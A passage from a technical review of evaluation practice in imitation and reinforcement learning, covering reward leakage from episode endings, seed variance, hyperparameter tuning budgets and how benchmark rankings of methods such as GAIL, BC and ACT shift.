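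An algorithm trained with a wrong reward can also succeed for reasons unrelated to episode endings. Li and colleagues found that all five algorithms reached expert level with wrong rewards on recordings of an expert in HalfCheetah, where every episode has the same length. An algorithm can act like the expert just by staying close to the expert's data. This is legitimate for an imitation method, which is meant to copy the expert, but it makes the task a poor test of reward learning.

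A poor return with a constant reward is informative only if researchers have tried enough constants and algorithms. Rewards of zero, +1 and −1 can produce opposite behaviour, and a benchmark that looks safe with CQL may not be safe with ATAC. The algorithm must also perform well with the true reward. In Shin and colleagues' experiment, training with the true reward gave a return of only 468 on expert HalfCheetah data, against 4,096 on medium-quality data. The constant reward's return of 511 on the expert data therefore reflects the algorithm's difficulties more than the properties of the benchmark.

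Li and colleagues propose publishing a score for each dataset: the best achievable return divided by the gap between that return and the worst return among the three wrong rewards. If the best return is 100, the score is 5 when the worst wrong-reward return is 80, and 1 when it is 0. A higher score means that the data alone account for more of the return.

### Fixed-length episodes and the objection to them

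The most direct remedy is to make every episode last the same number of steps. A constant reward then gives every policy the same total, so its sign no longer matters. The seals collection of test environments, which includes Freire and colleagues' tasks, takes this approach for walking robots. *imitation* (2022), which describes a software library of imitation methods, uses the seals versions of five robots for its benchmarks. Of these, HalfCheetah and Swimmer already had fixed-length episodes, and seals switches off early termination for Hopper, Ant and Walker.

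The objection is that many real tasks end: a robot arm should stop once it has placed the block, and a crash ends a drive. A method tested only on fixed-length episodes may never have had to learn when to finish, so it could fail on tasks like Kostrikov and colleagues' robot arm. The absorbing-state correction keeps endings in the task, but it has drawbacks. According to *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021), it turns a task of limited length into an endless one and requires extra code around each environment.

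Fixed episode lengths can also conflict with human demonstrations. In the door and hammer recordings used in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, people stopped when they considered the task complete, sometimes after more than 200 steps, but the learner always had to act for exactly 200. The paper notes that the learner may then be unable to match the human's distribution of states.

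Researchers who need tasks with real endings can instead test on pairs like Freire and colleagues', where the agent should survive in one task and end the episode in the other. A constant reward can't solve both tasks if researchers use the same reward formula for each, but it will if they choose its sign separately for each task based on the return.

Changing when episodes end can also leak reward information. In the original version of Meta-World, a collection of robot-arm tasks, successful and failed attempts all last 500 steps. Li and colleagues changed it so that an episode ends when the robot reaches the goal, and marked that ending in the data. When trained with wrong rewards, two of their algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, then generally matched or beat behavioural cloning. The marker gave them much of the information in the true reward, because it identified the successful attempts.

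## Experiments on random seeds and search procedures in deep reinforcement learning

Adversarial imitation methods train their policies by reinforcement learning, so anything that makes reinforcement learning results vary from run to run also affects them. Ho and Ermon's GAIL, for example, updates its policy with TRPO, an algorithm that other researchers have tested many times on the same simulated robots. GAIL's results may vary more than those of TRPO alone, because its reward comes from a discriminator that also starts from random weights and keeps changing during training. Evidence about this variation applies less directly to behavioural cloning, which doesn't use reinforcement learning.

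In ordinary reinforcement learning, the user has access to the reward, so choosing settings by return leaks nothing. These experiments therefore show the effects of random seeds and search procedures without leakage.

### One algorithm that looked like two

Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues began the critique in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017). They tested two common algorithms, TRPO and DDPG, on Hopper and HalfCheetah, varying one hyperparameter at a time and averaging five runs for each value. They then trained their best TRPO configuration with ten seeds, randomly divided the runs into two groups of five and compared the average learning curves. On HalfCheetah, the two curves looked like the results of different algorithms. A t-test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference this large, gave a p-value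 of 0.0016. On Hopper, the p-value was 0.18, which is not significant.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) reports exactly the same HalfCheetah test figures, so the two papers appear to describe one experiment rather than a result and a replication. The p-value also looks too small. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in only 126 ways, so even the most extreme division comes up by chance 0.8% of the time. Neighbouring points on a learning curve are closely related, so a test over whole curves may overcount the evidence. Still, the experiment showed that averages of five runs can differ enough to be mistaken for an improvement.

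Islam and colleagues also noted that several well-known code libraries included a function that searches for the best seed. Many papers reported only the maximum average return, a practice the researchers considered highly biased. After 500 iterations of TRPO on Hopper, their own maximum was 3,229 and their average return was 2,021.

Henderson and colleagues extended the tests to two more algorithms, PPO and ACKTR, and to different implementations of the same algorithm. Three public versions of TRPO, with the same network size, had average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. Enlarging PPO's policy network reduced its return on Hopper from 2,790 to 61. They point out that a larger network may need other settings changed too, so this result doesn't show that large networks are bad for PPO. A researcher could easily make a baseline look useless by changing one setting and leaving the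 rest alone.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) quantified the criticism. They first compared the same implementation of DDPG with itself on HalfCheetah, treating it as two algorithms with five seeds each, and found a significant difference (p = 0.031).

A comparison with few seeds can also miss a real difference. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG that explore in different ways, one by adding noise to its actions and the other by adding noise to its network's weights. In a pilot study with five seeds each, the mean returns were 3,523 and 4,905, and the standard deviations were 1,341 and 990. With N seeds for each version, the standard error of the difference between the means is

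√((1,341² + 990²) / N) = 1,667 / √N

With five seeds, the standard error is 745. If the true difference is 1,382, as in the pilot, it is 1.85 standard errors. The threshold for a one-sided test at the 5% level is about 1.88 standard errors with samples this small, so the test would miss the difference 51% of the time. With ten seeds, the standard error falls to 527, and the same difference is 2.62 standard errors. The threshold falls to 1.74, and the risk of missing the difference falls to 19%. When Colas and colleagues ran ten seeds of each version, the difference was 1,633 and the p-value was 0.0037.

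The calculation depends on the pilot's standard deviations, which tend to be too low when estimated from five runs. If the true difference is 0.9 standard deviations, 17 seeds per algorithm would give an 80% chance of detecting it, but if the pilot's standard deviations were 40% too low, the calculated number would be only seven. Colas and colleagues therefore recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot and more seeds in the main study than the calculated number.

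The same arithmetic applies to imitation papers. If seed noise has a standard deviation of 0.09 on the normalised scale, as in the earlier examples, a two-sided test needs 13 seeds per method for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.10, and 51 for a gap of 0.05. Most of the imitation papers discussed above used three to ten seeds, which would be enough only for larger gaps or for methods whose results vary less between seeds.

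Researchers disagree about which statistical test to use. Colas and colleagues found that with five seeds per group, the bootstrap gave a significant difference between identical algorithms about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. They recommend Welch's t-test, which allows the two algorithms to have different variances. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap for most comparisons because it doesn't assume that scores follow a particular distribution, but notes that the bootstrap generally needs more data. Colas and colleagues' measured error rates are a good reason to prefer Welch's test when there are fewer than 20 runs.

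### Published rankings with their uncertainty added

Many papers rank algorithms by one summary score over a set of tasks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) studied how much these scores depend on the number of runs. Their main case was Atari 100k, a benchmark in which a program learns each of 26 video games from two to three hours of play. Most papers using the benchmark had trained each algorithm three or five times per game. Agarwal and colleagues trained five published algorithms 100 times on every game, then repeatedly drew small samples from these runs to see what a paper with fewer runs might have reported.

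The usual summary, the median score across games, needed 50 to 100 runs to become reasonably precise. Even with 100 runs, two experiments with the same algorithm could differ by 20%. The algorithm OTR had a higher published median than the algorithm DER, but the larger sample suggested that DER may be better.

In another comparison, the selection rule mattered more than the seeds. The CURL and SUNRISE papers used scoring rules that involve taking a maximum, while other papers averaged the scores at the end of training. CURL had appeared to outperform DER, but when Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's rule, it did far better than the published CURL result, which is strong evidence for the opposite ranking. Much of SUNRISE's advantage over DER also came from its scoring rule. The same mismatch would have lowered an equally good method's score by about 15 points on Xu and colleagues'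 robot tasks.

The same team then re-examined other benchmarks. On six simulated control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones that their developers claimed to have beaten. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, the team estimated the probability that a run of the newer algorithm would beat a run of the older one on a randomly chosen game. For several claimed improvements, this probability was only 50% to 70%, and for one it was 40% to 50%. A small but real improvement would win only slightly more than half the time, so a figure of 60% doesn't mean that the claim has a 40% chance of being false.

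Agarwal and colleagues recommend replacing the median with the interquartile mean (IQM). To compute it, a researcher pools the normalised scores of all runs on all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. A plain mean can depend mostly on a few tasks with very high scores, and a median stays the same even if an algorithm scores zero on almost half the tasks. The IQM avoids the first problem, reduces the second and had much narrower confidence intervals than the median in their experiments. But it leaves out the worst quarter of runs, which may be the failures a user most needs to know about. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also recommend plotting the full distribution of scores.

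### Settings that fail on new seeds

The studies above mostly compare algorithms whose settings are already fixed. Eimer and colleagues instead examined how seeds affect the search for settings. They tuned PPO on Acrobot, where a two-part pendulum must swing its tip above a line, and another algorithm, SAC, on Pendulum, where a single rod must swing up and balance.

They compared three search methods. Random search trains randomly chosen configurations in full. DEHB trains many configurations briefly and continues with the most promising ones. PB2 trains several policies side by side and can change their settings during training. Each method had a budget of ten full training runs, and they repeated each search five times. They scored each configuration on one, three, five or ten tuning seeds, then retrained the winner with separate test seeds. (The paper gives the number of test seeds as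 five in the text and ten in a caption.)

The table shows the average score on the tuning seeds, followed by the score on the test seeds. Lower numbers are better.

| Task and tuning seeds | DEHB | PB2 | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, 1 | 71 → 341 | 305 → 354 | 78 → 137 |
| Acrobot, 3 | 76 → 381 | 301 → 411 | 88 → 99 |
| Acrobot, 5 | 79 → 465 | 229 → 472 | 89 → 117 |
| Acrobot, 10 | 156 → 465 | 405 → 474 | 108 → 100 |
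| Pendulum, 1 | 112 → 151 | 78 → 841 | 89 → 168 |
| Pendulum, 3 | 125 → 145 | 133 → 171 | 151 → 159 |
| Pendulum, 5 | 127 → 350 | 134 → 661 | 135 → 398 |
| Pendulum, 10 | 742 → 319 | 282 → 469 | 145 → 150 |

On Acrobot, the configurations that DEHB chose with one, three or five tuning seeds did more than four times worse on the test seeds than on the tuning seeds. DEHB had the best tuning scores of the search methods, but random search was clearly the best on new seeds. The study also reports that the search methods could match or beat the best single run from much larger sweeps. For DEHB on Acrobot, this comparison is between a tuning score of 71 and a best run of 81, where lower is better. Both are selected scores, and the same DEHB configurations averaged 341 on new seeds.

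The winner's curse explains why scores worsen on a retest, but it probably can't explain a change this large. An Acrobot episode lasts at most 500 steps, so a test score of 465 means training failed with almost every new seed. If successful runs take about 79 steps and failed ones 500, only one run in 12 succeeded. Such a configuration would succeed on all five tuning seeds about once in 250,000 tries. Some other difference between the tuning and test runs may have contributed. Random search's change from 78 to 137 with one tuning seed is a safer guide to the size of the effect.

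Either figure is large enough to distort a comparison. If a paper reports tuning-seed scores for its own method and test-seed scores for the baselines, the method could appear to beat an identical baseline by 78 to 137. Eimer and colleagues warn against mixing scores in this way.

### Why more tuning seeds stopped helping

Going from one tuning seed to three improved the test scores of all three search methods on Pendulum, and of random search on Acrobot. Beyond three, test scores generally got worse. Eimer and colleagues attribute this to the search becoming harder when configurations are scored on many seeds, because fewer configurations work with all of them and a small search may not find one. DEHB's tuning score on Acrobot, which rose from 79 with five seeds to 156 with ten, is consistent with this. Extra seeds also use runs that could have gone to more configurations, as in the earlier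 example with 125 runs.

The averages overstate the evidence that extra tuning seeds worsen results. With five tuning seeds on Pendulum, random search has a mean test score of 398 and a standard deviation of 486 over five searches. Four searches ending near 155 and one near 1,370 would give almost exactly these figures, so the apparent decline may come from a single failed search. With ten tuning seeds, random search had its best and steadiest result on Pendulum, a mean of 150 with a standard deviation of 5.

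Researchers who tune other kinds of algorithms had described over-tuning to seeds by 2007. Eggensperger and colleagues produced the effect in a logic solver by changing only the seeds. They trace the problem partly to researchers fixing a program's seed to make results reproducible, then tuning the settings to that seed. The extreme case is tuning the seed itself, as the seed-search functions in reinforcement learning libraries allow. Eggensperger and colleagues also point out that test problems may be scarce but new seeds are unlimited, so there is little reason to reuse the tuning seeds for the final score.

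### Ten thousand simulated papers

If tuning is noisy, some papers will rank algorithms in the wrong order even when nobody favours a particular method. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, estimated how often this happens. They tested four algorithms on six small tasks, with 48 or 72 settings of each algorithm. Two of the algorithms, DQN and DeepQ, were based on neural networks, and the other two were simpler. They trained every combination 250 times, which gave them a reliable ranking for each task. They then drew small samples from these runs to simulate 10,000 papers, each of which tuned every algorithm separately on each task. The table gives the percentage of simulated papers that reported a wrong order.

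| Runs per setting | CliffWorld | Acrobot | MountainCar | PuddleWorld | LunarLander | Cartpole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 47% | 22% | 18% | 16% | 7% |
| 10 | 19% | 31% | 9% | 16% | 7% | 0% |
| 30 | 14% | 22% | 7% | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These errors occurred even though all the algorithms had the same number of runs per setting. One cause is that scores often form separate clusters. With a common setting of DQN on Cartpole, about 70% of runs score around 20 and 30% score around 250. The mean is about 89, but hardly any run scores near that, and three runs can easily all come from the same cluster. The IQM would be about 43, which barely reflects the high-scoring runs.

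Patterson and colleagues propose choosing one setting per algorithm across all tasks. A researcher runs every setting a few times on each task, converts the scores to a common scale, and picks the setting with the best average. The researcher then trains that setting many more times with new seeds. With three tuning runs per task and 250 runs of the chosen setting, the overall ranking of algorithms was correct in all 10,000 simulated papers. This took about 1,762 hours of computing time, compared with 2,208 for tuning on each task separately with ten runs.

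The new procedure, which uses one shared setting for all tasks, measures something different from tuning on each task. Rankings on individual tasks were still less consistent under it, and only the average over all six tasks was stable. A shared setting also lowers scores, because an algorithm may need different values on different tasks. DeepQ looked reliable when tuned for each task, but with its shared setting it did worse than a random policy on CliffWorld and LunarLander.

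Tuning on only some of the tasks did not work well. In simulations, settings were chosen on two randomly selected tasks and tested on all six. With three tuning seeds, only about 40% of the simulated papers found the correct order. The order was still highly unstable with 100 tuning seeds, so the small number of tasks was itself a problem. An imitation researcher who tunes on a task with a known reward and then uses the same settings on another task is in a similar position. Hussenot and colleagues found that settings transferred poorly between robots, which suggests that the problem is at least as serious in imitation learning.

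### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent work supports the main findings but makes the advice on seeds more specific. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained two agents, one with memory and one without, on a small grid task with 30 seeds each, then replayed every trained policy several times to separate luck in training from luck in testing. About ten seeds, with both agents using the same seeds, would be enough to detect a 10-point difference in final success rate. A yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task would need about 100, because 76% of the variation in that verdict came from the test episodes. Replaying the same policies more often would reduce this variation without new training.

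*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark of safe reinforcement learning, reports that confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, so its experiments use ten. The standard formula predicts this pattern for any normally distributed score. The half-width of a 95% interval is 2.5 standard deviations with three seeds, 1.2 with five, 0.7 with ten and 0.5 with 20. The slower narrowing after five seeds therefore does not show that five are enough to distinguish two similar methods.

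Similar effects appear in neighbouring fields. *Phantom Gains* (2026) tested language models that train on their own answers. A method based on majority votes gained 20 problems and lost 11 with one seed, gained 19 and lost 29 with a second, and gained 18 and lost 24 with a third, so a paper with one seed could have reported either an improvement or a decline. In supervised learning, averaging over repeated splits of the data is the counterpart of scoring each configuration on several seeds. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that this substantially reduced over-tuning compared with using a single held-out set.

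Extra seeds can't make up for a search that misses the good settings, and *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* found that scores varied more between configurations than between seeds. Extra seeds also can't explain why one method wins. In Reveron-Fonseca's study, the agent with memory led by 25 percentage points, but most of that advantage came from knowing how much time was left. When an agent of the same size without memory also received the current time step, it came within 3.3 points on new maps. More seeds would have made the 25-point gap more certain without revealing its cause, just as they would not reveal that an imitation learner's return on Hopper comes from a reward for staying upright.

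## Comparisons that give every method the same search budget

The most direct way to correct for unequal tuning is to repeat the comparison with the same number of tuning trials for every method. Three large studies have done this for imitation methods or their components. Tuning changed some rankings, but so did the simulator, the source of the demonstrations and the set of test tasks. All three studies judged settings by environment return, so equal budgets did not remove reward leakage.

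### One comparison, run twice

Arulkumaran and Lillrank released the first version of their comparison in August 2021. They ranked a method called GMMIL first and advised readers to try non-adversarial methods. In September 2023 they replaced that version with one in which GAIL came first and GMMIL failed on every robot. Each version gave every method the same number of tuning trials.

GMMIL resembles GAIL without a discriminator. A fixed formula measures how similar two state-action pairs are, and the reward for a pair is

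average similarity to the expert's pairs − average similarity to the learner's own pairs

If a pair's average similarity is 0.8 to the expert's pairs and 0.3 to the learner's, its reward is 0.5. The learner therefore gains most from doing things that the expert does often and the learner does rarely. Not having to train a second network removes one source of instability.

| | 2021 version | 2023 version |
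|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning algorithm | PPO | SAC |
| Simulator | PyBullet | MuJoCo |
| Tuning trials per method | 20 | 30 for each number of demonstrations |
| Tuning objective | Average return | Lowest return among four robots |
| Seeds for the final scores | 5 | 10 |
| Best method | GMMIL | GAIL |

PPO learns from the current policy's latest experience and then discards it. SAC is off-policy, so it can store old experience and learn from it repeatedly, and it usually needs much less interaction with the environment.

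The 2023 version also tested BC, PWIL, AdRIL, RED and DRIL. AdRIL gives a fixed reward to the expert's state-action pairs and a penalty to pairs from the learner's earlier attempts. RED turns random network distillation into a reward. DRIL trains several cloned policies and rewards the learner where they agree. Each method learned from 5, 10 or 25 expert trajectories. All except BC then trained for a million steps, and Arulkumaran and Lillrank scored the final policies. The table shows returns with five trajectories, then with 25.

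| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 5,439 → 5,558 | 11,239 → 11,392 | 3,518 → 3,468 | 5,110 → 5,056 |
| PWIL | 3,168 → 5,040 | 10,776 → 10,786 | 3,530 → 3,418 | 3,679 → 3,855 |
| AdRIL | 1,192 → 5,246 | 37 → 11,244 | 3,584 → 3,580 | 169 → 4,963 |
| BC | 588 → 4,698 | 52 → 5,551 | 701 → 3,272 | 909 → 4,956 |
| GMMIL | 575 → −8 | 300 → 620 | 820 → 855 | 60 → 13 |
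| RED | −91 → 284 | −112 → −63 | 2,501 → 324 | 1,052 → 246 |
| DRIL | −89 → 1,078 | −63 → −60 | 367 → 9 | −21 → −30 |

GAIL's lead over BC depends heavily on the amount of data. BC barely works with five trajectories. With 25, it reaches 98% of GAIL's return on Walker2D and 94% on Hopper, but only 49% on HalfCheetah. Arulkumaran and Lillrank used every step of each trajectory. They point out that Ho and Ermon kept only a sample, and that BC does better with all the steps.

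They attribute the failures of GMMIL, RED and DRIL to the switch to off-policy learning. They had successfully tuned the original, on-policy forms of all three methods in an early version of their code. The off-policy forms failed despite considerable extra tuning and several attempts to stabilise them, so the 30-trial budget is probably not the main reason.

The failures would also have been hard to notice without the true reward, because the learned rewards rose during training as they would in a successful run. This fits Hussenot and colleagues' finding that imitation return is a poor proxy.

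Other changes may have contributed. To save computing time, the 2023 implementation of GMMIL compared the learner with a random batch of expert pairs, whereas the original method used all of them. The new tuning objective may also have hurt methods that performed poorly. If a method fails on HalfCheetah with every configuration, its lowest return stays near zero however well it does on the other robots. A configuration that earned 3,000 on Hopper and −60 on HalfCheetah would then have scored the same as one that earned 9 and −60. The average return, which the 2021 version used, would have distinguished them.

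So much changed between the two versions that we can't tell which change reversed the ranking. Each result is best read as a ranking of imitation methods combined with a particular reinforcement learning algorithm. The 2023 scores are therefore little reason to decide against using GMMIL with PPO.

### Whether 30 trials are equal for 7 and 18 hyperparameters

In the 2023 version, the search covered between 7 and 18 hyperparameters, depending on the method. Whether 30 trials per method make the comparison fair depends on how many of those hyperparameters matter. Suppose that half the range of each important hyperparameter is acceptable, and that a configuration works only if every important hyperparameter is in its acceptable range. With three important hyperparameters, one configuration in eight works, and 30 random trials have a 98% chance of finding at least one. With six, one in 64 works,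 and the chance falls to 38%.

Hyperparameters that have no effect don't make random search less efficient, so a method with 18 hyperparameters isn't necessarily harder to tune than one with seven. Arulkumaran and Lillrank used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next configuration. This can be more efficient than random search, but 30 results provide little information about 18 hyperparameters.

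A larger search space can also help a method. The options for GAIL included three reward formulas, three loss functions and several ways of regularizing the discriminator, many of them from separate papers. GAIL's entry in the table is therefore the best variant found in a family of algorithms, much like the ADVISOR group in Weihs and colleagues' study. DRIL and RED had fewer alternatives to search.

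Some scores suggest that 30 trials were too few for stable results. RED's return on Hopper was 2,501 with five trajectories, 323 with ten and 324 with 25. With the same numbers of trajectories, AdRIL's return on Ant was 1,192, 116 and 5,246. Extra expert data should not make imitation harder, so these swings probably reflect which configurations each search happened to find. The single setting shared by all four robots may also have been a poor fit for some of them.

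Each trial also seems to have used only one seed per robot, because that would account for the 2,880 trained agents the paper reports. Excluding BC, six methods with three amounts of data, four robots and 30 trials make 2,160 agents. Ten final seeds for each combination of method, amount of data and robot add the other 720. The final runs removed most of the luck from the reported scores, but they couldn't correct a search that had chosen a configuration because of a lucky seed.

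GAIL also benefited from earlier research that a count of trials doesn't capture. Arulkumaran and Lillrank took many of GAIL's options from *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, a study of more than 500,000 trained adversarial policies. There was no comparable study for GMMIL or RED. Arulkumaran and Lillrank acknowledge this and say that GAIL's strong result was unsurprising.

### Equal budgets for design choices

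*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* compares the components of adversarial methods instead of complete methods. It implements more than 50 design choices in one configurable program, including the reward formula, network size and reinforcement learning algorithm. It tests the program on ten tasks: five with Gym robots, three Adroit hand tasks with demonstrations from trained policies, and two of those hand tasks again with human demonstrations.

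They first trained more than 120,000 policies, drawing each of 57 settings at random. After removing the clearly poor options, they trained over 250,000 more with 43 settings still varying. They measured each policy's environment return ten times during training, over 50 episodes each time, and averaged the results. This average favours configurations that learn quickly, so it may rank them differently from a score based only on the final policy.

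To compare two options, the researchers found the 95th percentile of scores among all the configurations that used each one. They describe this as roughly the best score a user could expect from trying 13 random configurations of the other settings, since the best of 13 has about an even chance of exceeding that percentile. If the scores are approximately normal, the 95th percentile is 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, close to the expected best of 13, which is 1.67 above it.

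The 95th percentile, unlike the highest score, doesn't rise systematically with the number of configurations, so every option gets the same notional budget even if the researchers sampled some more often than others.

The researchers point out that random sampling favours options that work with almost any settings. When they gave each regulariser (a technique that stops the discriminator from fitting the demonstrations too closely) its own best settings, the ranking did not change. But the discriminator's learning rate mattered much more for some options than for others. Training without a regulariser worked best with a discriminator learning rate of 10⁻⁶, at least 100 times lower than the best rate for the policy. The true differences between the options may therefore be smaller than they appear from the percentiles.

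In a further test, they fixed the other hyperparameters at good values, tuned the learning rate and input scaling for each regulariser and task, and trained with 30 seeds. Regularisation made little or no difference on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. An earlier study that used a single configuration had concluded that off-policy methods needed one regulariser, the gradient penalty, to perform well. Comparing regularisers under a single configuration can make one look essential when changing the learning rate would have worked as well.

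### Choices that depend on who gave the demonstrations

Several of these comparisons came out differently when the demonstrations came from people.

| Choice | Better with demonstrations from trained policies | Better with human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward formula | AIRL | −log(1 − D) |
| Discriminator input | States and actions | States only |
| Regulariser | Spectral normalisation, among others | PUGAIL |
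| Discriminator size | Little effect, unless very small | Small |

The researchers suggest that timing explains some of this. The human recordings vary in length but the learner's episodes don't, so the learner might have to repeat a person's movement at a different speed. Matching the exact actions would then be a mistake.

Their explanation for the reward formulas is similar. With an ideal discriminator, the AIRL formula imposes an infinite penalty for visiting any state that the expert never visits. The penalty under −log(1 − D) is always finite, which is more forgiving when an exact match is impossible. The researchers acknowledge that these are hypotheses based on two tasks, door and hammer.

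Judging imitation by environment return is also a problem with the human demonstrations. On the door task, the benchmark's reward is highest when the door is fully open, but a person may stop slightly earlier. Some of the hammer recordings have such low returns that the researchers suspect the person failed. Selecting configurations by return can therefore favour policies that earn more reward by departing from the demonstrations. The researchers still consider return a reasonable measure overall. It is better suited to checking whether the task was completed than to choosing configurations.

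### Ten methods on 114 datasets

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (September 2026) is the comparison that covers the most datasets. The study trained 162,864 policies on 114 fixed datasets, with no practice in the environment, using nearly a million GPU hours. Half the datasets come from Atari games and half from simulated robots and mazes, which the study calls continuous control.

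Four of the ten methods are imitation methods: BC, Diffusion Policy, ACT and VQ-BeT. ACT predicts short sequences of actions, and VQ-BeT first compresses actions into a code. Five are offline reinforcement learning methods, which also use the recorded rewards: BCQ, CQL, IQL, ReBRAC and Decision Transformer (DT). The remaining method, BCP, is BC trained on a filtered part of the data. The Atari comparison included only BC, BCP, BCQ, CQL and DT.

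Most methods had about 200 tuning trials on each dataset. VQ-BeT had about 155, and it had the most hyperparameters to search, 12 compared with six for BC and ACT. If trial scores are normally distributed, having about 45 fewer trials would lower its expected best score by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so the larger search space is the more serious concern.

The researchers also checked whether their search ranges were wide enough. If good values lay outside a range, the best trials should cluster at its edges. They compared the top 10% of trials with all trials and found almost no extra clustering for most methods. CQL had the largest increase, at 4.8 percentage points.

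They tested the last checkpoint of every run in 100 episodes, so they did not select checkpoints by return. For most results, they averaged the scores of the best quarter of configurations for each method and dataset. If scores are normally distributed, this average is 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, about the same as the expected best of six random tries. It therefore depends much less on luck than the best of 200 would. As a check, they retrained the configuration at the 95th percentile with five seeds. By interquartile mean (IQM), the two continuous-control rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.94, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones.

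Established methods ranked differently after tuning. The researchers ran the original code of BCQ, CQL, DT, IQL and ReBRAC with the settings each method's developers recommended, or the closest published ones. On 49 shared datasets, BCQ ranked above IQL with those settings and below it after tuning. The same reversal appeared in the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall from the expert's score, counting scores above the expert's as zero shortfall. The tuned policies came from different implementations, so tuning may not explain the whole change. CQL's original code did about as well as its tuned version.

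BC also benefited from tuning. According to the study, earlier leaderboards often placed it near the bottom, but after tuning it ranked near the middle in continuous control. On Atari, BCP came first and BC second. The data may account for part of this improvement, because all the Atari recordings came from a well-trained policy, which suits a method that copies whatever it is given.

The next table gives the IQM for four of the methods. A score of 1 equals the average return of the recordings, so a method that learns from mediocre recordings can score well above 1.

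| Collection | Datasets | BC | BCP | BCQ | ACT | Best of all the methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 6 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.88 | ACT |
| Adroit | 12 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.61 | DT |
| Kitchen | 3 | 1.74 | 1.69 | 0.16 | 2.13 | ACT |
| PointMaze | 8 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.18 | BCQ |
| MuJoCo | 28 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.04 | IQL |
| Atari | 52 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.05 | not tested | BCP |

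ACT ranks first overall in continuous control, but four other methods each lead in some part of the table. On the MuJoCo robots, the usual test for imitation methods, tuned BC nearly ties the leaders. Many imitation papers report large gains over BC on the same robots because they provide very few demonstrations. Yang and colleagues, for instance, gave each method one trajectory, and BC averaged 4.56 out of 100. Both results can be correct, but a ranking from one trajectory doesn't apply when hundreds are available.

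### How many trials a ranking needs

The researchers used the full search as a reference and examined how quickly smaller searches approached its result. In continuous control, most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 trials. Similarly, the normal formula predicts that 25 random trials give 72% of the expected gain from 200, and 50 give 82%.

The ranking of methods took longer to settle. Several continuous-control methods have nearly equal scores, so a small late improvement in one can change the order while hardly affecting the average. On Atari, the ranking became fairly stable within 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores were still rising. The Atari comparison had only five methods, and BCQ was far behind the others.

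A researcher can therefore find good settings for every method and still not know which method is best. The study recommends 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise, though its results show that this may be too few to separate close competitors in continuous control. The smaller searches are also drawn from the same 200 trials as the full search, so their rankings must approach the full search's ranking as they grow. This makes the agreement look better than it would against an independent search.

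The number of trials matters less if researchers tune the wrong settings. For most methods, one to three hyperparameters accounted for most of the measured association with performance, but the important ones often changed between datasets. In continuous control, the discount factor mattered most for BCQ and network size mattered most for DT. The learning rate mattered most for ACT overall, but on some datasets the number of actions it carried out before predicting again mattered more. Giving every method an equal search over learning rates alone would therefore favour the methods for which the learning rate matters most.

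These results suggest that the number of hyperparameters is a poor guide to how much tuning a method needs. VQ-BeT had 12 hyperparameters, but the three most influential accounted for a median of 74.5% of the association with performance. That association was measured by rank correlation, which misses the effect of a setting that works best in the middle of its range and does not account for combinations of settings.

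### Configurations and seeds

Scores varied more between configurations than between seeds in 92% of method-dataset pairs, or 83% after the researchers removed outlying configurations. The 92% figure somewhat overstates the importance of settings, because the spread between configurations also includes seed noise. Even if settings had no effect, that spread would exceed the measured spread between seeds in roughly half the pairs. The observed share is well above half, so the main conclusion still holds.

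Among the best quarter of configurations, scores varied about as much as they did between seeds. Much of the difference between the best and tenth-best configurations may therefore be luck, and a researcher gains little by searching for the exact winner. This supports averaging over good configurations, or retraining one of them, instead of reporting the highest score.

### How the choice of datasets changes the winner

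Equal tuning doesn't prevent researchers from choosing test tasks that suit their method. *JumpStart* measures this risk by drawing 2,000 random subsets of the 57 continuous-control datasets at each of four sizes. It then counts how often a method other than the overall winner comes first by both IQM and optimality gap.

| Datasets in the subset | Subsets with a different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
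| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |

With 25 datasets, the rate was about 10%. These figures probably understate the problem for a new benchmark, because each subset is part of the full suite it is compared with. A subset of 20 contains more than a third of the datasets used for the full ranking.

These errors are accidental, but a deliberate search could distort a comparison more. The 8,000 subsets include one with 12 datasets that puts ACT clearly first, one with ten that does the same for DT, and one with 12 for BCQ. A paper could report any of these with equal budgets, many seeds and correct statistics. Choosing the test tasks after seeing the returns is selection by the true reward, even though it changes no policy.

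The study also grouped the datasets by who or what had produced the recordings: people, trained policies, cloned policies, scripted controllers, or planners combined with trained policies. When methods were ranked by IQM, the rankings from different groups had an average Kendall's tau of 0.17, compared with about 0.26 for random groups of the same sizes. A tau of 0.17 means that two rankings without ties agree on the order of about 59% of pairs of methods, compared with 50% by chance.

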